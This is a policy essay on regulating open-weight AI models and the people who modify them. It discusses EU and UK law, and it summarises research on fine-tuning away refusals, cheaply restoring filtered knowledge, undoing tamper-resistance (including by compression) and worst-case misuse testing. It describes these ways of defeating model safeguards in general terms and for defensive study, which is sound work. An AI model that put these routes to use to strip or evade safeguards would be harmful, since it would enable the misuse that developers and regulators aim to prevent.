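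A test of refusals doesn't measure whether the answers would help anyone cause harm, so a small model that gives useless instructions could fail while a more capable one passed. It also wouldn't detect an adapter that adds the likeness of a real person to an image model. Finally, somebody has to run the test, and a modifier who removed refusals on purpose has no reason to report the result.

The Act already assigns some responsibility for AI systems by purpose. As Hacker and Holweg note, a company that uses a general chatbot to screen job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model. But general-purpose models have no single purpose, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that their intended use and risk class can be hard to determine. A rule based on purpose works better for narrow tools, such as apps that undress people in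 photographs, which the EU now bans.

The remaining option is a threshold based on reach, which the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions. A law could apply once a derivative passed a certain number of downloads or users. This would spare most modifiers, since most of the models in Lin and colleagues' collection had relatively few downloads, and it would direct attention to the few models that many people use.

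However, a threshold based on reach would take effect only after a model had spread, when withdrawing it would do little good. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, and a popular model's total is split among the many pages that host compressed copies. A model can also do serious harm without many users, since one person might be the only one who ever uses an adapter to make sexual images of a former partner.

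## What can be asked of the developer of the base model?

A compute threshold that doesn't cover Marta can still cover the company whose model she changed. There are few such companies. The EU's Code of Practice explains how providers can comply with the AI Act, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By contrast, more than a thousand Hugging Face accounts have published models with their safeguards removed. A base developer that spends $13 million on computing for one model can also usually afford to test it.

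Until release, Alder has the only copy of Heron, so any change it makes before then will affect every later user, including those who have heard only of Heron-Noir.

Alder can't promise that nobody will misuse Heron, but it could test what an attacker could turn the model into, leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, try to make the weights harder to change, or release the model in stages.

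### Testing what an attacker could make

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this tests only the model as released. They worked at OpenAI and, before it released gpt-oss, tried to make the most dangerous versions of the model they could.

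OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained a version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. It complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

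The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It outscored human experts on written questions about biological threats but did worse than they did at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

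The hacking version hardly improved on the original. Its scores on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and no model could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most of the gains in biology had come from removing refusals and adding the browser, but the original gpt-oss had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores there.

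OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level in testing. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

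The study is a much better guide to the risk than a refusal rate, but it has limits. OpenAI was testing its own product. It did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. Its hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and it did not try putting back the biology documents it had filtered out of the training data.

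Comparing a model with what is already available has another weakness. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, and after enough releases open models may be very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

The results also go out of date. In 2025, every model Wallace and colleagues had evaluated was meaningfully below the High level for hacking. A year later, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was producing working exploits almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Better training methods could also make gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI managed to, and its weights will still be available when those methods are developed.

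Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, has endorsed this kind of testing in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework treats testing after hostile fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release, and recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones. One reason is that a professional team can modify a model once and publish the result for users who lack the skill to do it themselves. Models well below the frontier would need only a simplified evaluation.

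It would be more useful for Alder to find out what Heron can do once it has stopped refusing than to check whether its refusals survive fine-tuning. They probably wouldn't, so Alder would learn little from checking.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals is less dangerous if the model can't produce the harmful information anyway. The developer can try to ensure this by filtering that information out of the training data.

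O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They made a list of terms associated with biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of them, which was about 8% of the collection. A more selective version passed some of these documents to a classifier, which decided which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

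The models then answered questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not clearly decline.

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best post-training methods. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the post-training methods. The protection from this kind of filter would therefore probably survive an accidental change like Marta's.

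Reversing the filter would cost an attacker little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. If the same 305 million tokens were enough for Heron, which is ten times larger, the computing would cost about $260 at the price Marta paid.

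O'Brien and colleagues accept that this isn't much fine-tuning, but they expect the data to be harder to get. The dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. That is an obstacle for one person working alone, though it would be smaller if somebody published the data or a model already trained on it.

For some models, the data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their performance on other tasks almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and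 $79.

A weak filter may achieve almost nothing. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Once neither model refused, they did about equally well in biology. Mistakes are also expensive to correct. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed. Alder might then have to spend another $13 million.

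Developers may be able to strengthen a filter by training the model in reverse on some of the removed documents, so that it gets worse at predicting them. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) did this at regular intervals throughout training, with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest.

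That is a promising trend, but the absolute amount of compute was still tiny. Training a billion-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly half a minute on an H100. Nobody has shown that the trend continues in models the size of Heron.

Even a perfect filter doesn't stop a model from using information it is given after training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtered models could answer the questions when given the relevant passage, so a model with a search tool may be able to look up what it never learned. A person with the same tool could look it up too, which limits how much the model adds. Combining the filter with another safeguard stopped the models from using the passages they were given, but this protection failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

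Filtering training data seems to keep out knowledge that comes from a small, specialised set of documents. It doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without precise facts. It also does little against sexual images of real people, because people who modify the model can supply the person's likeness.

### Making the weights resist change

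In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method called TAR for building tamper-resistant safeguards. It trains a model against simulated attackers and is meant to make removing a safeguard take effort closer to retraining the model than to a brief fine-tune. If this worked, a developer could add the protection to a finished model without repeating the original training.

O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR because it was expensive and delicate. They also cite two later studies in which it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. They report that attackers can consistently undo existing techniques of this kind within several hundred training steps. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the tests developers use can make such safeguards look more durable than they are.

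The most recent results come from *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, a paper from the AI company Reflection. Proud and Fram (2026) looked for a method that developers could use when a test reveals a dangerous ability. The method had to remove the ability, survive an attack on the weights and leave neighbouring skills intact. They tested methods on harmless substitutes for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge of geography, film directors and the programming language Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method met all three requirements.

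Some models had only stopped giving the answers. Two of them refused all 159 geography questions, but when asked to judge a list of possible answers that included the right one, they picked it 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the unmodified model.

Experiments with the programming language Perl show how hard it is to remove a skill from a model cleanly. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell from 46% to 11% in six training steps. Similar runs often damaged the model's skill in Bash, another programming language, before they had removed enough of its skill in Perl. Editing a single layer did less damage and stayed within the limits on side effects in all five runs, but all five models regained at least half of the lost skill after training on eight examples.

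Proud and Fram also tried to protect the refusals themselves. One method preserved at least 89% of refusals against the kind of attack it was designed for. But after eight steps of ordinary fine-tuning, no model, protected or not, refused more than 20% of requests. Alder would have to anticipate every kind of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Even compression can undo this sort of safeguard. Proud and Fram cite a study in which storing a model's weights less precisely restored information that its developers had tried to remove. Jonas could therefore weaken one of Alder's protections just by compressing Heron to fit on a laptop. Alder would need to test compressed copies as well as the original file.

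These experiments used small models, and someone may still find a better method. Proud and Fram plan to look for one, but conclude that removing abilities after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". A law requiring tamper-proof weights would be unreasonable when nobody knows how to make them, but a law could still require developers to test any resistance to tampering that they advertise.

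### Releasing in stages

Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to the framework it co-wrote, security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions, then Zhipu gave wider access through an API, and it released the weights last. Zhipu's release statement is dated 14 August 2026, and the weights were public by early September.

By the end of that month, versions without safeguards were circulating. A staged release can't prevent this, because its protection ends when the last stage begins. But it gives software companies time to use the model to find and repair their own flaws before attackers have it, and it lets the developer cancel the final stage if early users find something serious.

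Staged release is more useful against hacking than against biological threats. A software company can often fix a flaw in days or weeks, although many of its customers will take longer to install the update. A few weeks' notice would do much less to prepare a country for a new disease.

### What is left when the refusals are gone

Some of these measures protect a model's refusals, and others limit what the model can do or who can use it.

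| Measure | What it protects or limits | What is left once someone removes the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Refusals | Nothing |
| Refusals hardened against attack | Refusals, against some kinds of attack | Nothing |
| Removing an ability after training | The ability | Some protection, which brief fine-tuning often undoes |
| Filtering the training data | Specialised knowledge | The gap in knowledge, until someone supplies the missing data |
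| Staged release | Access, for a limited time | Control over access until the weights are public |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | Nothing directly, but it informs the decision to release | A realistic estimate of the danger |

Refusals are still useful because most people use a model as they find it, and a refusal may stop somebody acting on impulse. But if a law only required Heron to refuse harmful requests, Heron would comply on the day of release, and within a week people could have made derivatives that no longer refuse. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size. Developers who rely on refusals alone therefore take a bigger risk with each new generation.

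### What the EU's Code of Practice asks

The EU already asks for some of this from providers of systemic-risk models, even if they release the weights. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code of Practice is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign it must still comply with the AI Act in some other way.

Signatories write a safety framework before release, assess the risks and decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the rule for their tests as requiring developers to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match what potential misusers could do, such as fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so for these models the rule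 points towards a study like OpenAI's.

According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code also lists safeguards for developers to consider, including training the model to refuse harmful requests and phasing in access, starting with registered users of an API. Refusal training is the safeguard that modifiers remove most easily. Phased access can protect an open-weight model only until the developer publishes the weights, so deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable matters more than for a closed model.

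None of this applies to Alder, because Heron is below the systemic-risk threshold. Alder could publish Heron in the EU without testing what the model can do after fine-tuning.

### Would such duties end open release?

AISI helped develop the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, and in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* it calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation". If Alder had to guarantee that no version of Heron would ever cause serious harm, its only safe choice would be to keep the weights private. Many supporters of open models opposed California's SB 1047 for a similar reason, although the bill required only reasonable care.

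A duty to test is much less demanding. OpenAI released its model after carrying out its worst-case study. A test costing $1 million would add about 8% to Alder's computing bill, and a university releasing a small model could run a far simpler one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle course, presents measures like these as a way to make openness secure enough to continue. Whether Alder should also compensate victims is a separate question. So is the question of modifiers' duties, which Williams and colleagues weigh against those of original developers.

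This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. A test is useful only if some models can fail it, and the developer of a model that failed would have to keep it closed or delay its release. People who value open release will want to know who sets the standard and whether it accounts for similar models already public. Withholding Heron would achieve little if an equally capable model were already available to download.

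### Useful and harmful knowledge overlap

The same facts about viruses can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon, and someone who can find a software flaw can repair it or exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* considers it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. It also reports that removing a whole scientific field seems to provide durable protection, while removing a niche topic does not. The most effective filters may therefore be the ones that limit legitimate users most.

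The experiments show some of this downside. Glarou and Jaggi's method made models worse at medicine and, to a lesser extent, biology. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their general tests might not detect the loss of knowledge that a virologist would need.

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a virologist could give it the relevant papers. A developer could also publish a filtered model and offer an unfiltered one through an API to people it has vetted. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests a similar division for closed models. The paper acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but considers it safer than relying on current post-training safeguards.

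These answers are reasonable for biology, where the dangerous material is fairly specialised, but weaker for hacking, because a model without information about software flaws would be poor at programming. Testing and staged release are more promising for hacking.

### Many leading developers are in China

If only American and European developers had to test and filter, attackers could choose a Chinese model, as many modifiers already do. The rules might also push ordinary users towards Chinese models if filtering made Western ones less useful.

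The AI Act covers foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, so Moonshot and Zhipu have the same duties there as a European company. Those duties are harder to enforce against a company that gives its weights away and earns its money outside Europe, because a fine matters less to it. Even if such a company withdrew from Europe, copies of its models would stay online.

Chinese institutions have shown some concern about the problem, however. In its *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, accepts worst-case testing and staged release in principle. The framework also reports that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. But the framework is voluntary, and it describes the safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 only in general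 terms.

Governments also have reasons to regulate their own developers lightly. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting open AI, and that the US government sees strategic value in advanced open-weight models. A country that wants the world to build on its models may hesitate to delay their release. But hackers can use a Chinese model against Chinese hospitals and banks as easily as against foreign ones, so the Chinese government has its own reason to want the most capable models tested before release.

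## What can be asked of the people who modify models?

Alder can estimate what other people might do with Heron, but only Marta knows how she trained Heron-Noir and can test it before she uploads it, which is a reason to give her some duties of her own. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford compared three approaches that the EU and the UK could take, separately or together.

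### Three approaches

Governments could regulate modifiers directly. A regulator could then act against someone who had made a dangerous change, and a careful modifier would know what the law required. But the law would cover far more people than one that applied only to the original developers. During 2023, the number of organisations using a Microsoft service that lets customers modify OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 to 18,000. Regulation also tends to burden small companies most, and people who can't afford to comply may give up their projects or ignore the rules.

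Governments could instead make base developers prepare for later changes, which would keep the number of regulated companies small. A developer might vet customers before letting them fine-tune, watch for prohibited training or leave a safety margin in its own risk assessment. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures would be impractical for open models. Alder can't see what Marta does on a rented GPU or cut off her access. It can still test Heron, publish the results and leave a safety margin, but a regulator would have no power over a modifier who ignored Alder's warnings.

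Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law instead of creating new duties. Courts can deal with harms that no lawmaker predicted, and modifiers would pay only for harm that happened. But victims may struggle to prove that a developer was careless, and modifiers can ignore guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance first. They say governments that regulate base developers should also require those developers to consider how people are likely to modify their models. Duties for modifiers would follow if enough harm still involved modified models.

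The weakness of this plan is that it depends on evidence that is hard to collect. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of harm from modifiers "surprisingly scarce", and suggest this may be partly because a causal link is difficult to prove. A government that waits for proof could therefore delay action for a long time even if the harm is real.

### Choosing which modifiers to regulate

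Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate modifiers only if the modifiers have probably raised a risk to an unacceptable level, and only if regulating them as well as the base developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. A legal criterion for identifying such modifiers should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many other people. Williams and colleagues list fifteen candidate criteria, all with drawbacks. The table applies seven of them to someone who removes a model's refusals for a few dollars.

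| Criterion | Main weakness | Would it cover a cheap removal of refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Poor guide to risk | Rarely |
| Cost or compute of the change | Modifiers can stop just below the threshold | No |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Modifiers can stop just below the threshold | No |
| Type of data, such as material on biological weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary science | Only if the training used such data |
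| Change to safety features | Ignores the size of the change | Yes |
| Gain in capability | Measurable only after the change | Usually not |
| Unrestricted release | Misses models released in other ways | Yes, along with most harmless derivatives |

Inexpensive modifications can also make a model much more capable. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied improved test scores more than training with five times the compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

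Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a test that combines several criteria and would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. These people would have duties if they had significantly altered the model's safeguards "intentionally or knowingly", or had other reasons to believe that their change could create an unacceptable risk. Those reasons might include a warning from the base developer, much better performance in a dangerous field, or heavy use of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest 10% of the threshold for regulating base developers as a possible starting point for compute. If that threshold were the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, 10% of it would cost about $2 million on rented H100s.

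Modifiers who met the test would have to register with an authority and describe the model, their changes and its intended use. They would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it, for example by adding new safeguards or restricting who could use the model. Williams and colleagues also consider other duties, such as updating the model's documentation and reporting safety incidents to the base developer.

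Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this test would cover deliberate removal of refusals however little compute it took. Marta would probably not be held responsible, because she didn't know that she had weakened Heron's refusals. But requiring knowledge gives modifiers a reason not to check their models, because someone who never tests a model can truthfully say they didn't know. Requiring a short test of refusals before publication would remove that incentive.

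For someone who removes refusals on purpose, the duties would come close to a ban on publishing the result. They can't restore the safeguards without undoing their own work, and they can't restrict the use of a model that anyone can download. Their remaining option would be to show that the model is safe enough without refusals. Williams and colleagues suggest an exemption if the base developer has already shown this. OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss could support such an exemption, and one set of tests could be enough for hundreds of modifiers.

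Aviation regulators already work in a similar way. A company fitting new wingtips to a certified aircraft must show that the whole aircraft is still safe, while minor changes need much less scrutiny. Such rules would be harder to enforce for AI models, because aircraft are difficult to hide and a person needs only a computer and a username to release a modified model.

### Modifiers who are anonymous or abroad

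The number of modifiers may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In early 2026, they were publishing about 338 models a month with safeguards removed, not counting copies. If a regulator spent two working days on each, it would need about 31 full-time reviewers. In practice it would need fewer, because many of these models are small and the law would probably not cover their base models.

Finding the people responsible is harder. A regulator would see a username, and the person behind it might live in a country with no such law. If the UK alone required registration, modifiers elsewhere could ignore the requirement and people in Britain could still download their models. Companies and university researchers would register because they have reputations to protect, but someone building a tool for fraud would not. Williams and colleagues accept that modifiers may not comply if they think enforcement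 is unlikely.

Closing an account is also a weak penalty for most modifiers. Most have published only one model with its safeguards removed, so they would lose little, and they could open another account.

Direct duties could still work for modifiers a regulator can find. A few very active accounts have produced almost a third of the safety-removed originals, and some of their owners may have businesses or public profiles. Duties on modifiers the regulator can't find would depend largely on the host's willingness to enforce them.

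### The EU's ban on sexual imagery tools

For one kind of harm, the EU has chosen a rule based on purpose and safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, and both took effect on 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second prohibition excludes cartoonish depictions, and edits to existing intimate pictures that don't make them more revealing or explicit.

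A provider breaks the law by putting a system on the EU market if the system is intended to make this material. The provider of a general image generator can also break the law if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Businesses and other professional users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material.

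The accompanying explanation lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and giving people a way to report abuse. To be adequate, they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or hear about, although what is reasonable depends partly on how they released the system, including whether it was open source.

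The ban was a late addition. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's original proposal did not include it, and the Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's own process for reviewing banned practices.

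Before the law was final, the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch raised a concern about open-source developers. Its *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when somebody else misuses their system. The final law partly meets this concern by requiring only reasonable safeguards.

For open image models, the base developer's responsibility depends heavily on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Adapters that depict a particular person are easy to make, and loading a finished one takes a few clicks. If loading one counts as a significant modification, base developers can leave that risk to the people who made the adapters, but otherwise they may have to guard against adapters that other people have already published. The regulation doesn't define the phrase, and the ban is too new for courts to have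 settled what the phrase means.

### Is an adapter an "AI system"?

The AI Act's prohibitions apply to AI systems. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. An adapter isn't even a complete model, so read literally, the prohibitions don't cover someone who only uploads one. But a company that combines the adapter with a base model and offers the result through a website has supplied a system.

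One can reasonably argue for a broader reading of the ban. Cleaning training data and teaching refusals are both done to models, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to influence model developers. *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritise training-data filters. A court might also be reluctant to exempt an adapter whose only use is to sexualise a named person.

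The literal reading is still stronger. Elsewhere in the same regulation, lawmakers listed AI systems, AI models, tools and components separately, but in the ban they wrote only "AI system".

Amateurs may also be outside the ban because its rule against supplying these systems covers only commercial activity, and many adapter authors are hobbyists. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to individuals acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home has therefore probably not broken this law, though he may have broken a national criminal law, which the Act leaves in place. The ban is much better suited to companies that run nudification apps than to people who make and share adapters.

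### The UK's broader offence

The UK has avoided the question of what counts as a system. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The Act defines a "thing" to include a program, a service and "information in electronic form". An adapter file fits that description, whether or not its author runs a business.

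A person has a defence if they received the file without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who possesses or supplies such a file also has a defence if they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. Other defences cover work to prevent or investigate crime, and online safety work by Ofcom, the media regulator. The offence can apply to British nationals and companies acting abroad, which partly solves the problem of modifiers in other countries.

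The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* reports that in 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation found offenders sharing guidance on making models from existing abuse images, which victimises the children in those images again.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026. Only some of its provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. In July, the official text still marked the child abuse offence as not in force.

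A parallel offence for tools that make fake intimate images of adults appears to be in force. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 seven key policing changes now in force* lists "image generators" with other intimate-image offences. In October, the Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

### Why bans suit single-purpose adapters

An adapter trained to make child abuse images has no legitimate use for the public, so banning it does not harm other users. Its training images, name, advertisement or its maker's messages with customers may reveal its purpose. The UK wording depends on what someone made or adapted the thing for, which a prosecutor could often prove in such a case.

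If somebody removes all of Heron's refusals and describes the result only as "uncensored", a novelist, a security tester and a fraudster could all use the same file. Lin and colleagues found that many models without safeguards are for uncensored content in general. Their makers could truthfully say that they had no particular harm in mind, so a ban that depended on purpose would miss these models. A ban on any model that could help a criminal would cover them, but it would also cover many unmodified models.

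An image generator with its safeguards removed is an intermediate case. Whoever removed them may not intend any abuse, but the EU's rule on missing safeguards could apply once a company offers the generator as a system. Text has no equivalent rule. The EU ban and the UK offences both concern images or similar material, so they don't cover Heron-Noir, whatever text it generates.

Some adapters also have an ambiguous purpose. One author may publish an adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness, and another may publish one for sexual content that depicts nobody in particular. A user who loads both can make sexual images of the actress, which the law is meant to prevent, even if neither author intended this. People who publish celebrity models seldom advertise a sexual use, so a prosecutor would need other evidence of how they expected people to use the models.

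Lawmakers could extend purpose-based bans to models advertised for fraud or cyberattacks. That would give police a clear basis for acting against sellers who openly promote criminal uses, but a seller could avoid the ban by deleting the advertisement without changing the model.

### When a new purpose makes a system high-risk

Purpose also matters for lawful uses. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an existing system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. High-risk areas include employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

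If the firm with the writing app sold a version that ranks job applicants, it would have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation, test the system's accuracy and make sure people could oversee its decisions. These duties would apply no matter how little compute the firm had used.

If a different company had supplied the original app, that company would no longer be the provider of the modified version. Under the amended Article 25, it would have to give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. But it could avoid this duty by clearly stating, even in a single sentence of the documentation, that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The new provider would then have to meet all its duties without that help.

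Suppliers of models and components must also agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system that uses their products. Free open-source tools and components are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. Marta would probably be exempt if she had published a free adapter, but Alder would not be, even though it gave Heron away to strangers.

These duties don't begin until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. They will also do little about models with their safeguards removed, because removing refusals doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk.

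### Hobbyists and companies

Marta loses control of Heron-Noir when she publishes it, but a company that sells access to a similar model can keep as much control as the developer of a closed model. Venice.ai, for example, offers open-weight models through a website and an API, and has advertised its service as private and uncensored. Such a company can block requests for child abuse images while still allowing violent fiction. It also has revenue and a business address, so a regulator can find it.

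More can therefore be asked of a seller than of a hobbyist. A seller can test each model before offering it, filter the most dangerous requests and respond to reports of abuse. The Digital Omnibus makes a similar distinction, suggesting that providers who keep control of a system through a website or platform could track and report how people misuse it. If Venice.ai offers an image generator in the EU, the ban requires reasonable safeguards against non-consensual intimate images, even if the company advertises the tool as uncensored.

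Venice.ai has promised not to store customers' conversations on its servers, which attracts people with good reasons for secrecy as well as people planning crimes. The promise still allows blocking, because a filter can check a request and then discard it, but it makes past abuse harder to investigate. Customers who leave a company because of its filters may also download the same open-weight models and run them with no filter at all.

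Hobbyists could reasonably take a few inexpensive steps. The voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues propose would ask them to choose well-documented base models, update that documentation, report incidents and look into any change they suspect has raised a risk. Marta could name Heron as her base model, describe her training data and publish the results of a refusal test run before and after fine-tuning. The computing for the test would probably cost less than a dollar.

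### What nineteen creators think

Some hobbyists would welcome clearer instructions. *Policy or Community* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. Seventeen also had a full-time job, and two took paid commissions.

Twelve of the creators agreed that platforms should prohibit models capable of serious harm, such as those that produce child abuse images. Seven had reservations about strict rules. They didn't object to preventing obvious harm, but they couldn't be sure their own models were safe, because they had built them on other people's work and couldn't control what users did later. One man had seen pornographic images made with his model against his wishes. Another creator thought that he should build a model safely but that "users should be responsible how they use it".

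The creators often complained that the rules were vague. They wanted to know which training images were acceptable and how to check a finished model. Without official instructions, they relied on their own judgement or tested other people's models with a few prompts before building on them. One participant, who makes football memes, feared that a ban on models of real people would treat his jokes as abuse.

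Most of the creators took advice from small online communities, usually on the chat service Discord. These groups punished members who copied someone else's model or failed to give credit. They were less strict about models that could harm outsiders. Many creators also wanted legal ownership of their derivatives, but Kang and colleagues warn that they may still resist responsibility for the harm their models cause. One participant said that "ethics are boring" and blamed audience demand for the supply of sexually offensive models.

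The interviews suggest that checklists and examples of prohibited models would help well-meaning creators. The interviews are a poor guide to other creators because the sample was small, all the participants made image models, and people who deliberately make abusive models would be unlikely to volunteer. The researchers also noticed in pilot interviews that people tended to give socially acceptable answers about responsibility.

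### The case for free modification

Modifiers make models that base developers would never prioritize. One of Kang and colleagues' participants found that a popular image model produced Japanese kimonos or something unrelated when asked for a hanbok, a traditional Korean dress. He collected and labelled pictures of hanbok and trained a version that could draw them. Another creator made a model for Afro hairstyles. If everyone had to register before modifying a model, some of these models would probably not exist.

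People who publish removal tools and safety-removed models often go further and argue that the owner of a computer should decide what its software will do. A base developer's refusals also reflect its own values and legal position. For example, someone who removes a refusal to praise Tibetan independence is undoing political censorship. Users also have more ordinary complaints, such as when a model won't help Marta with a murder scene or a security worker with malicious code.

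Researchers need models without refusals to find out how dangerous a base model could become, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They also have to modify models to study how refusals weaken by accident. A law that prohibited such changes would make it harder to detect the risks it was meant to reduce.

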